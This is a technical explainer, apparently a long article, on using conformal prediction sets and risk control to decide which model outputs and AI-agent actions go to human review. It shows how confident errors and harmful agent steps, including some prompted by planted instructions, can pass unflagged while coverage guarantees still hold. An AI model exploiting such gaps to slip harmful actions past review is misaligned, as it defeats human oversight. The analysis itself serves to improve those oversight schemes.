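# Which cases conformal uncertainty flags fail to send to human review

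## How does conformal prediction decide which cases a human reviews?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a predictive model's output is. It returns a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set is a list of candidate answers that contains the right one at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90% of the time. The rate holds for any model, however poor or opaque, as long as the data meet a weak assumption. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022).

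Designers of oversight schemes also use the size of these sets to decide which cases a person checks. They treat a set with one answer as a confident prediction and a set with several as a doubtful one that needs review. This is appealing because it directs human attention to cases where the model is unsure, and the method has a proven error rate. But that rate is an average over all cases, reviewed and unreviewed, easy and hard, so it doesn't establish that the cases that skip review are safe. Going through the procedure by hand helps show why.

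### From scores to a set

Most applications use split conformal prediction, a version from 2002 that requires training the model only once. It runs as follows.

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Take n further labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set. For each one, compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the right answer fits the case according to the model (higher is worse). A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
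3. Choose an error level α, the share of cases whose set may miss the right answer. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, score every candidate answer and put into the prediction set each one whose score is at or below the threshold.

In an invented example, a model classifies biopsies as benign, low-grade cancer or high-grade cancer, and a pathologist has labelled 19 of them for calibration. Each biopsy's score is one minus the probability the model gave the pathologist's label. From lowest to highest, the scores are: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.91. For the last biopsy, the model gave the pathologist's label a probability of only 0.09. With α = 0.1, the rule gives (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the eighteenth score,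 0.70, and a new biopsy's set includes every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. With α = 0.2, the threshold drops to the sixteenth score, 0.55, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.45.

| New biopsy | Benign | Low-grade | High-grade | Set at α = 0.1 | Set at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | benign | benign |
| B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | benign, low-grade | benign |
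| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | benign, low-grade | empty |

At α = 0.1, biopsy B's prediction set contains two labels, so a pathologist would review it. At α = 0.2, the same probabilities yield a single label, and the biopsy is not sent for review. Tolerating more error makes prediction sets smaller, which can be mistaken for confidence.

A calibration set of n cases cannot usefully support an error level α below 1/(n+1). With 19 cases, that limit is 0.05. For any lower α, the threshold would be the twentieth smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so every prediction set contains every label and every case goes to a human.

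### Why the rate holds

The proof is short enough to give here. Take the new biopsy's score for its right label, which nobody knows yet, and add it to the 19 calibration scores to make 20. The right label is in the set exactly when this new score is no higher than the eighteenth smallest of the old ones, which is to say when it ranks eighteenth or better among the 20, counting from the smallest. If the new case is in no way special, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. Eighteen of them are good, and 18/20 is 90%. For general n, and leaving ties aside,

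P(right answer is in the set) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

If no scores are tied, the probability also exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1), so the method does not reach its target by producing needlessly large sets.

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them into any order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool of records, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. To keep the cases exchangeable, the calibration cases must stay out of training. A model tends to overfit the cases it trained on, which makes their scores too low, and a threshold computed from those scores would also be too low.

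The coverage proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give valid sets, which then contain a random selection of labels just large enough to reach the target rate. Coverage would be correct, but using set size to flag cases for review would select them at random. Set size can separate hard cases from easy ones only if the score function does.

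### From a set to a flag

A case is usually flagged for human review unless its prediction set is a singleton, meaning it contains exactly one answer. Cases without a flag are accepted, and an accepted case with a wrong answer or a harmful action is a missed error.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tried this on 794 prostate biopsies with α = 0.001. For 175 biopsies (22%), the set held both labels, benign and cancer, so a pathologist would review them. No set was empty. One cancer passed as benign, whereas accepting the model's single best guess for every biopsy gave 14 errors, counting both missed cancers and benign biopsies labeled as cancer. In the harder task of grading the 354 cancers, lowering α from 0.33 to 0.2 cut errors from 98 to 62 but raised the number of multi-label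 sets from 72 to 153.

Systems built on language models now use the same rule. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues have a language model propose a robot's next steps as multiple-choice options, including one for "not listed here". If the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it acts if only one option remains in the set and otherwise asks. Their guarantee is about completed tasks, so in addition to coverage they assume that the person always picks the right option when it is offered. In plans with many steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are no longer exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence of steps as one case and score it by the correct step in which the model is least confident.

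Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, apply the rule to three language models that debate exam questions over several rounds. Each model states a probability for every option, and the system averages these across models and uses split conformal prediction to produce a set of answers. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, they go to a human expert as a shortlist. With this kind of score, the system acts when the top answer's probability is at least t and the runner-up's is below t, where t is the lowest probability that gets an answer into the set. Wang and colleagues found that plain cut-offs on the top probability, or on how spread out the probabilities are, caught wrong answers about as well. The conformal version adds the shortlist and a coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds for a debate round fixed in advance and does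 not automatically extend to a system that keeps debating until a round leaves only one answer in the set.

Empty prediction sets need their own rule, and papers differ on it. An empty set never contains the right answer, so each one counts toward the allowed error level, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes. Wang and colleagues treat an empty set as an anomaly and order a full manual review. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) also sends empty sets to a human, because they do not identify a decision to release. By contrast, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which sorts cases into violation and no violation, adds the model's top label whenever the set would be empty. The set then holds one label, which means "proceed".

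Adding a label to empty sets can stop any case from being flagged. In that scheme, each of the two labels has its own threshold, and a set can contain both labels only if the thresholds add up to at least one. If the model is accurate enough to push the sum below one, every borderline case gives an empty set. The added label turns that set into a singleton, so no cases go to human review.

Review costs money, so there is pressure to flag fewer cases. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score function designed to produce more singletons at the same coverage. It reports that this can often cut the share of non-singleton sets by about 20% while only slightly increasing average set size. In an oversight scheme, this means people review fewer cases, but the coverage guarantee does not establish whether the newly accepted cases should be accepted.

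The other common kind of flag uses a single risk score for each case or action instead of a prediction set. The system lets low scores through and holds back the rest, and conformal risk control sets the cut-off from calibration data. This method extends conformal prediction from one kind of error, a set that misses the right answer, to any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the cut-off moves. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate mobile apps. The agent executes an action if its risk score is at most τ, and the loss is 1 if the action is both harmful and executed, and 0 otherwise. The rule takes the largest τ for which (harmful calibration actions with scores at or below τ, plus 1) / (n+1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration actions and α = 0.01, up to nine harmful ones may score at or below τ. Under exchangeability, the expected share of new proposed actions that are harmful and executed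 is then at most 1%, where the total includes actions that were held back.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. The rank argument proves marginal coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the case, Y is its right answer and C(X) is its prediction set. This probability is an average over calibration samples and new cases. Conditional coverage is much stronger, because it requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every individual input x. Group-conditional coverage falls between the two and requires the bound to hold within each of some stated groups.

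An example from Angelopoulos and Bates shows how far apart these can be. Of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to a group whose sets always contain the right diagnosis, and the other 100 belong to a group whose sets never do. Overall coverage is 90%, exactly as promised. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will fall after treatment. At a nominal 95% the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25, so long as the older patients make up the difference. (They also explain why no method can promise conditional coverage for every input without assumptions about the data.)

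Coverage does not measure whether a doctor will review the 100 badly served patients. If the model is unsure about them, their prediction sets contain several wrong labels or none, and a doctor sees every one. If the model is sure and wrong, each set is a singleton containing a wrong label, and the system accepts all 100 without review, even though overall coverage is still 90%. Coverage below 1 − α within a group, class or region is called under-coverage, and it does the most damage when the sets are singletons, because none of those cases is flagged.

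### Common misreadings of the guarantee

A method's 90% coverage describes what happens over many draws of calibration sets and new cases. The most common mistake is to conclude that when a patient's set contains only "benign", there is a 90% chance that this patient's biopsy is benign. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, compare this to the familiar error of taking a 95% confidence interval to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Biopsy A in the table might belong to a kind of tissue on which the model is nearly always wrong, and its set would look the same. The 90% isn't the accuracy rate among singletons either, because their error rate is a different quantity from α.

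The medical literature can give the impression that conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the individual patient. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that presents the method as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The confusion is understandable because the prediction set depends on the patient's own data, although the guarantee does not. A commenter proposed the more modest reading that a flag means the model cannot classify this observation at the desired level of confidence. Hullman accepted this, provided that nobody takes that level as a probability for the observation.

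A subtler version of the mistake is to expect 90% coverage from any one calibration set. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months, but the 90% is also an average over the calibration sets it might have drawn. True coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where n is the number of calibration cases and l is (n+1)α rounded down. With the 19 biopsies above and α = 0.1, there is roughly a one in twelve chance that true coverage is below 80%, even when every assumption is satisfied. With 1,000 calibration cases, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. Ren and colleagues, using 400 calibration scenarios, calibrate at a stricter level, chosen so that the promised success rate holds with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set.

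The nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits a case according to the model. Hullman also finds papers that misread it as a measure of how unusual the case is. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.97 for a kind of image that was not in its training data, the score for "benign" is 0.03 and the case skips human review. An empty set is also weak evidence that a case is unusual. Biopsy C got one at α = 0.2 only because the model spread its probability over three labels.

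The simplest form of conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average across all cases, but some variants give guarantees within named groups or classes. Hullman and colleagues note that the stronger group guarantees require more data.

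## What does the guarantee say about the cases that are not flagged?

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 new biopsies through the three-label model from the earlier example, at α = 0.1, with counts that are also invented. The prediction set holds one label for 300 biopsies, and the system accepts those labels. The other 700 biopsies go to a pathologist. Of the accepted labels, 60 are wrong. Of the reviewed biopsies, 30 have a two-label set that leaves out the right label. If the hospital had skipped review and taken the model's top label every time, it would have mislabeled 240 biopsies.

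Four different error rates come out of these counts, and they are easy to confuse.

| Rate | What it counts | Here | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage | Sets that miss the right answer, out of all cases | 90/1,000 = 9% | Conformal prediction, at α |
| Joint rate | Cases both accepted and wrong, out of all cases | 60/1,000 = 6% | Conformal risk control, at α; conformal prediction, indirectly |
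| Error among accepted cases | Wrong cases, out of accepted cases | 60/300 = 20% | Methods built for accepted cases |
| Escape rate | Accepted cases, out of all wrong cases | 60/240 = 25% | Separate calibration for the class that must not slip through |

The coverage guarantee holds because the miscoverage rate is 9%, below the 10% limit. But one in five of the patients whose cases were not sent to review has the wrong diagnosis on file.

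*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* shows the same gap in real lung-cancer data. A model predicts whether a patient will die within two years, and the system releases a patient without review only if the prediction set contains just "survives". At α = 0.1, the system initially sent every patient to review. When the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to the lower death rate of the new hospital population, the review rate fell to 42.5%. Coverage changed little, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but 14.8% of the released patients died within two years, and 39% of all the patients who died had been released.

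Deaths made up 22.8% of the cohort, so the 39% of them that were missed and not reviewed were 8.9% of all patients. Miscoverage was 9.0%, so nearly every miss allowed under the guarantee was a dying patient whom nobody reviewed. The cohort was small (123 patients, 28 deaths) and the 39% varied a lot between random splits of it, so the exact figure means little, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

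### A ceiling from α and the singleton rate

Ordinary conformal prediction does imply something about accepted cases. A wrong singleton is a set that misses the right answer, so wrong singletons can't outnumber misses:

P(singleton and wrong) ≤ P(set misses the right answer) ≤ α.

Dividing by the share of singletons gives a bound on the error among them:

P(wrong | singleton) ≤ α / P(singleton).

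At α = 0.1, if 30% of cases are singletons, up to a third of the accepted answers may be wrong (0.1/0.3). If 80% are singletons, that ceiling falls to 12.5%. If 10% or fewer are singletons, it reaches 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection.

The true error can be much lower than the ceiling. In the invented example it was 20%, because 30 of the misses fell in two-label sets and coverage was slightly above target. But the proof does not guarantee that misses will fall in the sets that people review. That depends on the score function and the model.

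The ceiling is useful when α is very small. For the prostate biopsies of Olsson and colleagues, with α = 0.001 and 78% singletons, the ceiling is 0.13%. The 619 accepted biopsies included one missed cancer, a rate of 0.16%, which is as close to the ceiling as one can expect from a single error.

The same division gives an upper limit on the escape rate, the share of errors that are not flagged. Accepted errors are at most α of all cases, so the escape rate is at most α divided by the share of cases that are errors. For the lung-cancer patients this limit is 0.1/0.228, or 44%, and the audit found 39%. If the event to be caught is rarer than α, the limit is 100%, so the system could leave every patient with that event unflagged and still meet its coverage target.

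Calibrating the dangerous class separately bounds the share of dangerous cases that escape review. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applies this to photographs that must meet 14 passport-style criteria. A photograph passes only if all 14 prediction sets contain just "compliant". For each criterion, the threshold for "violation" is calibrated only on photographs that violate it, so a photograph with that fault passes with probability at most α. All 14 sets contained the correct label for only about 27% of photographs. This joint coverage is very low, but the bound on accepted violations doesn't require all 14 sets to be correct.

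### Total harm or harm per accepted case

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) names two of these rates. Let L be the loss if the system acts on a case (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), and let ψ be 1 if it acts and 0 if it abstains. Marginal deployment risk is E[Lψ], the joint rate. Selective deployment risk is the expected value of the average loss over the cases the system acts on, where the average counts as zero if it acts on none.

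A bound on the joint rate limits total harm. In a ward with 50 patients a day and α = 0.02, it allows an average of one accepted error a day. One error is tolerable if the system accepts 45 patients, but if it accepts only five, a fifth of its unreviewed answers may be wrong and the bound still holds. Bai and Jin recommend the joint rate when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the selective rate when only low-risk cases should be accepted.

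A bound on the error rate among accepted cases is stronger than a bound on the joint rate. It also bounds the joint rate at the same level, because the accepted cases are never more than all the cases, but the reverse doesn't hold. Some methods bound the error rate among accepted cases directly, including *CASEL* (2026) for tool-using agents. These methods have to control a ratio whose denominator is random, which *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives as the reason this is harder than controlling an average over all cases.

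### With two labels, the ceiling becomes an equation

Many review schemes have only two labels, such as benign and cancer, or safe and harmful. A set with both labels can't miss the right answer and an empty set can't contain it. Every miss is therefore either an empty set or a wrong singleton:

1 − coverage = P(empty) + P(singleton) × P(wrong | singleton).

*Classification with Reject Option* rearranges this to get the error rate of singletons. If no set is empty, the singletons are exactly the cases without a flag, and

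error among accepted cases = (1 − coverage) / (1 − flag rate).

The table applies this to 1,000 cases at exactly 90% coverage. Each row is a different model, because at a fixed α the model determines how many cases get a flag.

| Flag rate | Accepted cases | Wrong among them | Error among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 70% | 300 | 100 | 33% |
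| 80% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The number of missed errors is the same in every row, so at the same coverage, a system that sends 800 cases to a doctor misses as many errors as one that sends none. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all 100 allowed misses are among the cases nobody reviews. Reducing the number of missed errors requires a lower α.

The last row is what a model would produce if it gave "cancer" a random probability between 0 and 1, whatever the biopsy looked like. The score of the right label would then be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold for 90% coverage would be about 0.9, and a set would hold only one label when the model gave that label a probability above 0.9. This would happen for 20% of biopsies. Half of these accepted diagnoses would be wrong, even though the model would appear confident in each one and coverage would be 90%.

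The equation can estimate the error rate among singletons without new labels. With n new cases, e empty sets and s singletons, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. If 1,000 new cases at α = 0.1 yield 20 empty sets and 400 singletons, about (100 − 20)/400, or 20%, of the singletons are wrong. A hospital could compute this every week from counts of set sizes. The estimate assumes that coverage is 1 − α, so it fails if the new cases differ from the calibration data. *Classification with Reject Option* finds it noisy at large α, where there are many empty sets and few singletons. The hospital also cannot compute it separately for true cancers and true benign cases, because without labels nobody knows which class the empty sets belong to.

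True coverage varies from one calibration set to another, which also affects the estimate. *Classification with Reject Option* points out that earlier papers ignored this variation, so their formulas are approximately right only for large calibration sets. To keep misses below 10% with 90% probability over the draw of 500 calibration cases, the standard correction is to run the method at a target error rate of 0.1 − √(ln 10 / 1,000), or about 5.2%.

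Changing α can't produce every flag rate either. As α rises, two-label sets shrink to singletons, and later singletons shrink to empty sets. A nearest-neighbour model on a chemical dataset produced at most about 40% singletons at any α, which meant flagging at least about 60% of cases. Two values of α can also give the same flag rate, and then the smaller one gives fewer errors.

With three or more labels, a set of two can miss the correct one. Some of the misses may therefore be in reviewed cases, so the equation becomes an upper bound again.

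### What happens when the score is built to produce singletons

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* also considers the case where the only penalty is for having more than one label. Adding a second label incurs the penalty, but adding more doesn't increase it, so there is no advantage in stopping at two. The resulting sets contain either the model's top label alone or every possible label.

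A set with every label can't be wrong, so all the misses that α allows fall on singletons, and the two-label equation holds for any number of labels. The paper doesn't report the error among singletons, but for this pure version we can compute it from the coverage and the share of larger sets, because empty sets were very rare. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the small language model Llama-3.1-8B had 95.0% coverage, and singletons made up 45.6% of its sets. About 11% of the accepted answers were therefore wrong (0.050 / 0.456), at a nominal error level of 5%. The rate is also about 11% for microscope images of kidney cells, and about 7% for everyday photographs from ImageNet, where singletons were far more common.

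The usual score, one minus the probability of the label, made only about 32.5% of the MMLU sets singletons at the same coverage. The pure singleton version therefore leaves people about 131 fewer questions to review per 1,000. But it turns all 50 allowed misses into missed errors, whereas with the usual score some of the 50 are almost certainly in sets of two or three options that a person would see.

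The researchers don't report how many unflagged sets miss the true label, but their ImageNet results contain a hint. They sorted sets into bands by size and measured how far coverage strayed from 95% in the worst band. For the usual score with one of the image models, that band was off by about 20 points, which puts its coverage near 75%. It can't have been the band of singletons, which made up about 53% of all sets. If a quarter of those were wrong, they alone would account for misses on 13% of all images, but total misses were 5%. The badly covered sets were therefore larger ones, which a review scheme would have flagged.

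The paper recommends a compromise between the two scores. On MMLU, it gave about 41% singletons, with an upper bound of 12% on their error rate. A designer can reasonably use such a score in an oversight scheme if they set α according to how many missed errors they will tolerate. It would be a mistake to keep the α that was acceptable under the old score and treat the drop in review as a gain with no downside.

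### When harmful actions are rarer than the budget

Conformal risk control picks the largest cut-off τ that keeps (harmful calibration actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) within the budget α, where n is the number of calibration actions. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration actions, 8 of them harmful, and the budget is 1%. At the highest possible τ, every action goes through and the ratio is (8 + 1)/1,001, or just under 0.9%. This is within the budget, so the rule picks that τ and flags nothing. The guarantee holds because an agent that does harm 0.8% of the time stays under 1% even without a gate, but the escape rate is 100%. The result is the same whether the risk model is perfect or random.

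The rule can stop actions only if the budget α is below the rate at which the agent proposes harmful ones. When harmful actions are rare, a budget that low requires a lot of calibration data. For example, if 0.8% of all actions are harmful and the aim is to let through at most a tenth of those, the budget is 0.08%. Since α can't usefully be lower than 1/(n+1), where n is the number of labelled actions, calibration requires at least 1,249 of them. Around ten of those would be harmful, and the rule would have to set τ below the scores of all ten.

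Counting harm per step can hide it even when harm per task is common. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, study agents that carry out tasks of several steps while instructions planted in the data they read try to redirect them. If one step in a 20-step task leaks a private file, 5% of the steps are harmful, and a 5% budget per step allows the whole task to run. Yu and colleagues replayed 984 logged tasks from each of two mid-sized language models. A gate calibrated on harm per executed step stayed within its budget. Yet at three of the four settings shown, the share of tasks in which harm occurred was the same as with no gate: 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%. Gates calibrated on whether the task as a whole did harm kept that share within budget on average, though at strict budgets they stopped almost every task. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the per-step gate also saw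 less of the history.)

### The phone agent's two harm rates

*CORA*, the gate for phone-operating agents, mixes up two of the four rates. Its formula averages over all proposed actions, including those held back, so it bounds the joint rate. But the paper says that with α = 0.01, on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are the executed ones, and the formula doesn't limit harm among those to 1%. Up to 1.25% of them may be harmful if the agent executes 80% of its proposals, and up to 10% may be if it executes only 10%.

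The paper's appendix defines both rates, and its results on Phone-Harm, a benchmark of phone tasks, show that the choice between them matters. The table compares the AutoGLM agent with no guard to the guarded system on the 150 harmful tasks.

| Share of steps | AutoGLM alone | *CORA* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and executed, out of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Executed, out of all steps | 44.44% | 79.80% |
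| Harmful, out of executed steps (as reported) | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| Harmful, out of executed steps (first row divided by second) | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Sent to a second model for diagnosis | 1.58% | 19.23% |

The guarded system did slightly worse than the agent with no guard on the joint rate, which is what the method controls, but better on harm per executed step. Both can be true because it executed far more steps. The paper calls the second row the "goal achievement rate", but by the appendix's definition it only measures how much the agent did. The main text describes the last row, the "over-intervention rate", as false alarms on safe tasks, while the appendix defines it to include every step sent to the second model, rightly or not. The rate was only 0.42% on the matching set of 150 benign tasks.

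These figures can't all follow the stated definitions. Harm among executed steps can't be lower than the joint rate, since the same harmful steps are divided by a smaller number, but it is lower for three of the eight systems in the paper's comparison. GPT-5, for instance, has 0.34% against a joint rate of 0.40%. The numbers do fit the definitions when harmful and benign tasks are pooled. In the pooled results, the share of executed steps that were harmful was almost the same with the guard (2.44%) as without it (2.48%), and the joint rate was again higher with the guard (2.19% against 1.79%). The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to any of these results, because people wrote the benchmark tasks separately from the calibration data.

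A test on 1,075 held-out actions, with a budget of 5%, comes closer to the conditions of the proof. Conformal risk control set a threshold of 0.952. The agent executed 90% of its actions under that threshold, and 2.42% of all actions were harmful and executed, which is within the budget. Under a fixed threshold of 0.5, the agent executed 86% of its actions, and 0.56% of all actions were harmful and executed. The calibrated threshold therefore let the agent execute four percentage points more of its actions, but about four times as many harmful ones. This follows from the rule's design, since it looks for the loosest threshold that the budget allows, and 5% was a loose budget when a fixed threshold could keep the rate to 0.56%.

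## Why do confident errors go unflagged?

A conformal flag depends only on the nonconformity score, and most scores come from the model's own probabilities. A wrong answer with a probability near 1 therefore skips review just as a right one would.

### One wrong biopsy under two scores

In the invented biopsy example, biopsy D is a high-grade cancer, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.01. The model is unsure about biopsy E. The table compares two common scores at α = 0.1. The first, used so far, is 1 minus the label's probability. The second is the cumulative-probability score, known as APS (adaptive prediction sets), which adds up the probabilities of all the labels that the model ranks above the label in question. (Some versions also count all or a random part of the label's own probability.) The threshold for the first score is still 0.70, and we assume that the same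 calibration biopsies give a threshold of 0.60 for the second.

| | Benign | Low-grade | High-grade | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: probability | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| D: one minus probability | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.99 | benign |
| D: cumulative score | 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 | benign |
| E: probability | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | |
| E: one minus probability | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.80 | benign |
| E: cumulative score | 0 | 0.52 | 0.80 | benign, low-grade |

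Only the cumulative score flags E, and D goes unflagged whichever score is used. In this version of the cumulative score, a set is a singleton exactly when the top label's probability is above the threshold, so the flag is a cut-off on the model's confidence, and the calibration data determine only where the cut-off lies. The cut-off would have to rise to 0.96 to flag D, and then biopsy A from the first example, which the model called benign with a probability of 0.90, would need review too.

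Language models also make errors like D. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models give wrong answers with high certainty, that these errors recur across different settings, and that existing mitigation methods help little. *HACK* (2025) counts a case only if the model knows the right answer, gives a wrong one to a natural prompt, and has a certainty above a set cut-off. It found such cases across models, including larger and instruction-tuned ones. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree can miss consistent errors, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. This evidence concerns measures of certainty, not conformal flags, but a conformal score built from the same certainty would put these answers in small sets.

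### Where the misses fall

*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) tested both scores on 20,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible labels, at α = 0.1. It sorted the photographs by how high the model ranked the right label.

| Rank of right label | Photographs | One minus probability: coverage | Average set size | Cumulative score: coverage | Average set size |
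|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% | 1.5 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 2–3 | 2,578 | 81% | 2.6 | 78% | 15.7 |
| 4–6 | 717 | 23% | 3.0 | 68% | 31.7 |
| 7–10 | 334 | 0% | 2.9 | 63% | 41.0 |
| 11–100 | 622 | 0% | 2.7 | 55% | 57.8 |
| 101–1,000 | 81 | 0% | 2.4 | 23% | 96.7 |

With the simpler score, the sets for the model's worst mistakes were about as small as those for its near misses, so set size didn't separate the two. The cumulative score gave larger sets to harder photographs, but even these larger sets often left out the right label.

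Angelopoulos and colleagues also grouped the cumulative score's prediction sets by size. They proved that if coverage were 90% for every input, it would also be 90% within every size band, so coverage other than 90% in any band is evidence of uneven coverage. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Labels in set | Photographs | Coverage | Misses (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
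| 0–1 | 11,627 | 88% | 1,400 |
| 2–3 | 3,687 | 91% | 330 |
| 4–6 | 1,239 | 91% | 110 |
| 7–10 | 688 | 93% | 50 |
| 11–100 | 2,207 | 94% | 130 |
| 101–1,000 | 552 | 97% | 20 |

Small sets are under-covered and large ones over-covered, and more than two-thirds of the misses are in the band of smallest sets, which a review scheme would mostly accept. Many of these misses are empty sets, which make the result look worse for oversight than it is. The tested version counts a random part of each label's own probability, which brings coverage to exactly 90% but sometimes leaves a set empty. Labels enter a set in order of probability, so a set can miss a right top label only by being empty. By the first table, this happened to about 5% of the 15,668 photographs with a right top label, or roughly 780. Subtracting these from the misses in the smallest band leaves about 600 photographs with a wrong top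 label. That is about 5% of the band, compared with 22% of all photographs, so the flag was useful here. It still let through up to about 600 confident errors, out of the model's roughly 4,300 wrong answers.

RAPS, the paper's method, penalizes labels far down the ranking, which changes how often sets of different sizes miss the right label. With the strongest penalty tested, coverage rose to 93% in the band of smallest sets and fell to 83% in sets of four to six labels. This is an improvement for a review scheme because a person checks the larger sets, although those with four to six labels omit the right answer about one time in six.

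### Coverage falls as overconfidence rises

Set size is only a rough guide to how overconfident a model is. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, measured overconfidence more directly. They sorted test images into ten bands by the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top label, and split each band by where the model ranked the right label. They did this for ImageNet, Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene), and a "long-tail" version of each, in which some classes have as few as five training images. Whenever the top label was wrong, coverage fell as the model's confidence rose and as it ranked the right label lower, each with the other held roughly constant.

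Kaur and colleagues expect this pattern on other datasets too because it follows from their score, the version of the cumulative score in the biopsy example. If the top label is wrong, the right label ranks below it, so the right label's score is at least the top label's probability. When that probability exceeds the threshold, the set can't include the right label. Coverage among these errors is therefore zero, and every set is a singleton.

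The pattern remained in Kaur and colleagues' models even though they had already applied temperature scaling, the usual method for correcting overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme, and developers choose it so that stated confidence matches accuracy on average.

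Confident errors can stay unflagged after temperature scaling because it applies the same temperature to every case. At a temperature of 2, the top probability falls from 0.96 to 0.78 for biopsy D and from 0.52 to 0.42 for biopsy E. D still looks safer than E, and the conformal threshold, recomputed from the softened probabilities, moves down with them. With only two labels and the simpler score, temperature scaling can't change any prediction set, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

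With more labels, temperature scaling can change the prediction sets, but not by finding the errors. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) reports that it barely changed set sizes on ImageNet with the simpler score (the average went from 1.95 to 1.92 for one network). With the cumulative score, average set size rose from 6.3 to 11.1, while coverage of the worst-served classes improved somewhat. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024), lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 made a network more confident and cut its average set from 20 labels to 5. A developer could reduce the review load this way without making the model any better at the task.

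### Adding a trust score

If the probabilities can't reveal a confident error, the flag needs some other information. Kaur and colleagues would ideally set the threshold according to the model's confidence and the rank of the right label, but nobody knows that rank for a new case. They replace it with an existing measure called the trust score:

trust = distance to the nearest training example of any other class / distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class.

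The distances are measured between the network's internal representations of the images. If biopsy D is 8 units from the nearest benign training biopsy and 4 from the nearest high-grade one, the trust score of "benign" is 4/8 = 0.5, which is a reason to doubt that label however high its probability. The method then fits a threshold that varies smoothly with confidence and trust, so a confident prediction with low trust can get a higher threshold and a larger set. A simpler version groups cases into bins by confidence and trust and computes one threshold per bin.

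The table shows the results with the cumulative score at α = 0.1. The gaps are the average distance between a bin's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

| Data and threshold | Average set size | Gap by confidence and rank | Gap by confidence and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, single threshold | 4.3 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, one per bin | 7.2 | 23.8 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, smooth | 22.4 | 23.7 | 4.4 |
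| Places365, single threshold | 14.2 | 25.6 | 5.8 |
| Places365, one per bin | 12.8 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| Places365, smooth | 16.0 | 22.1 | 4.4 |

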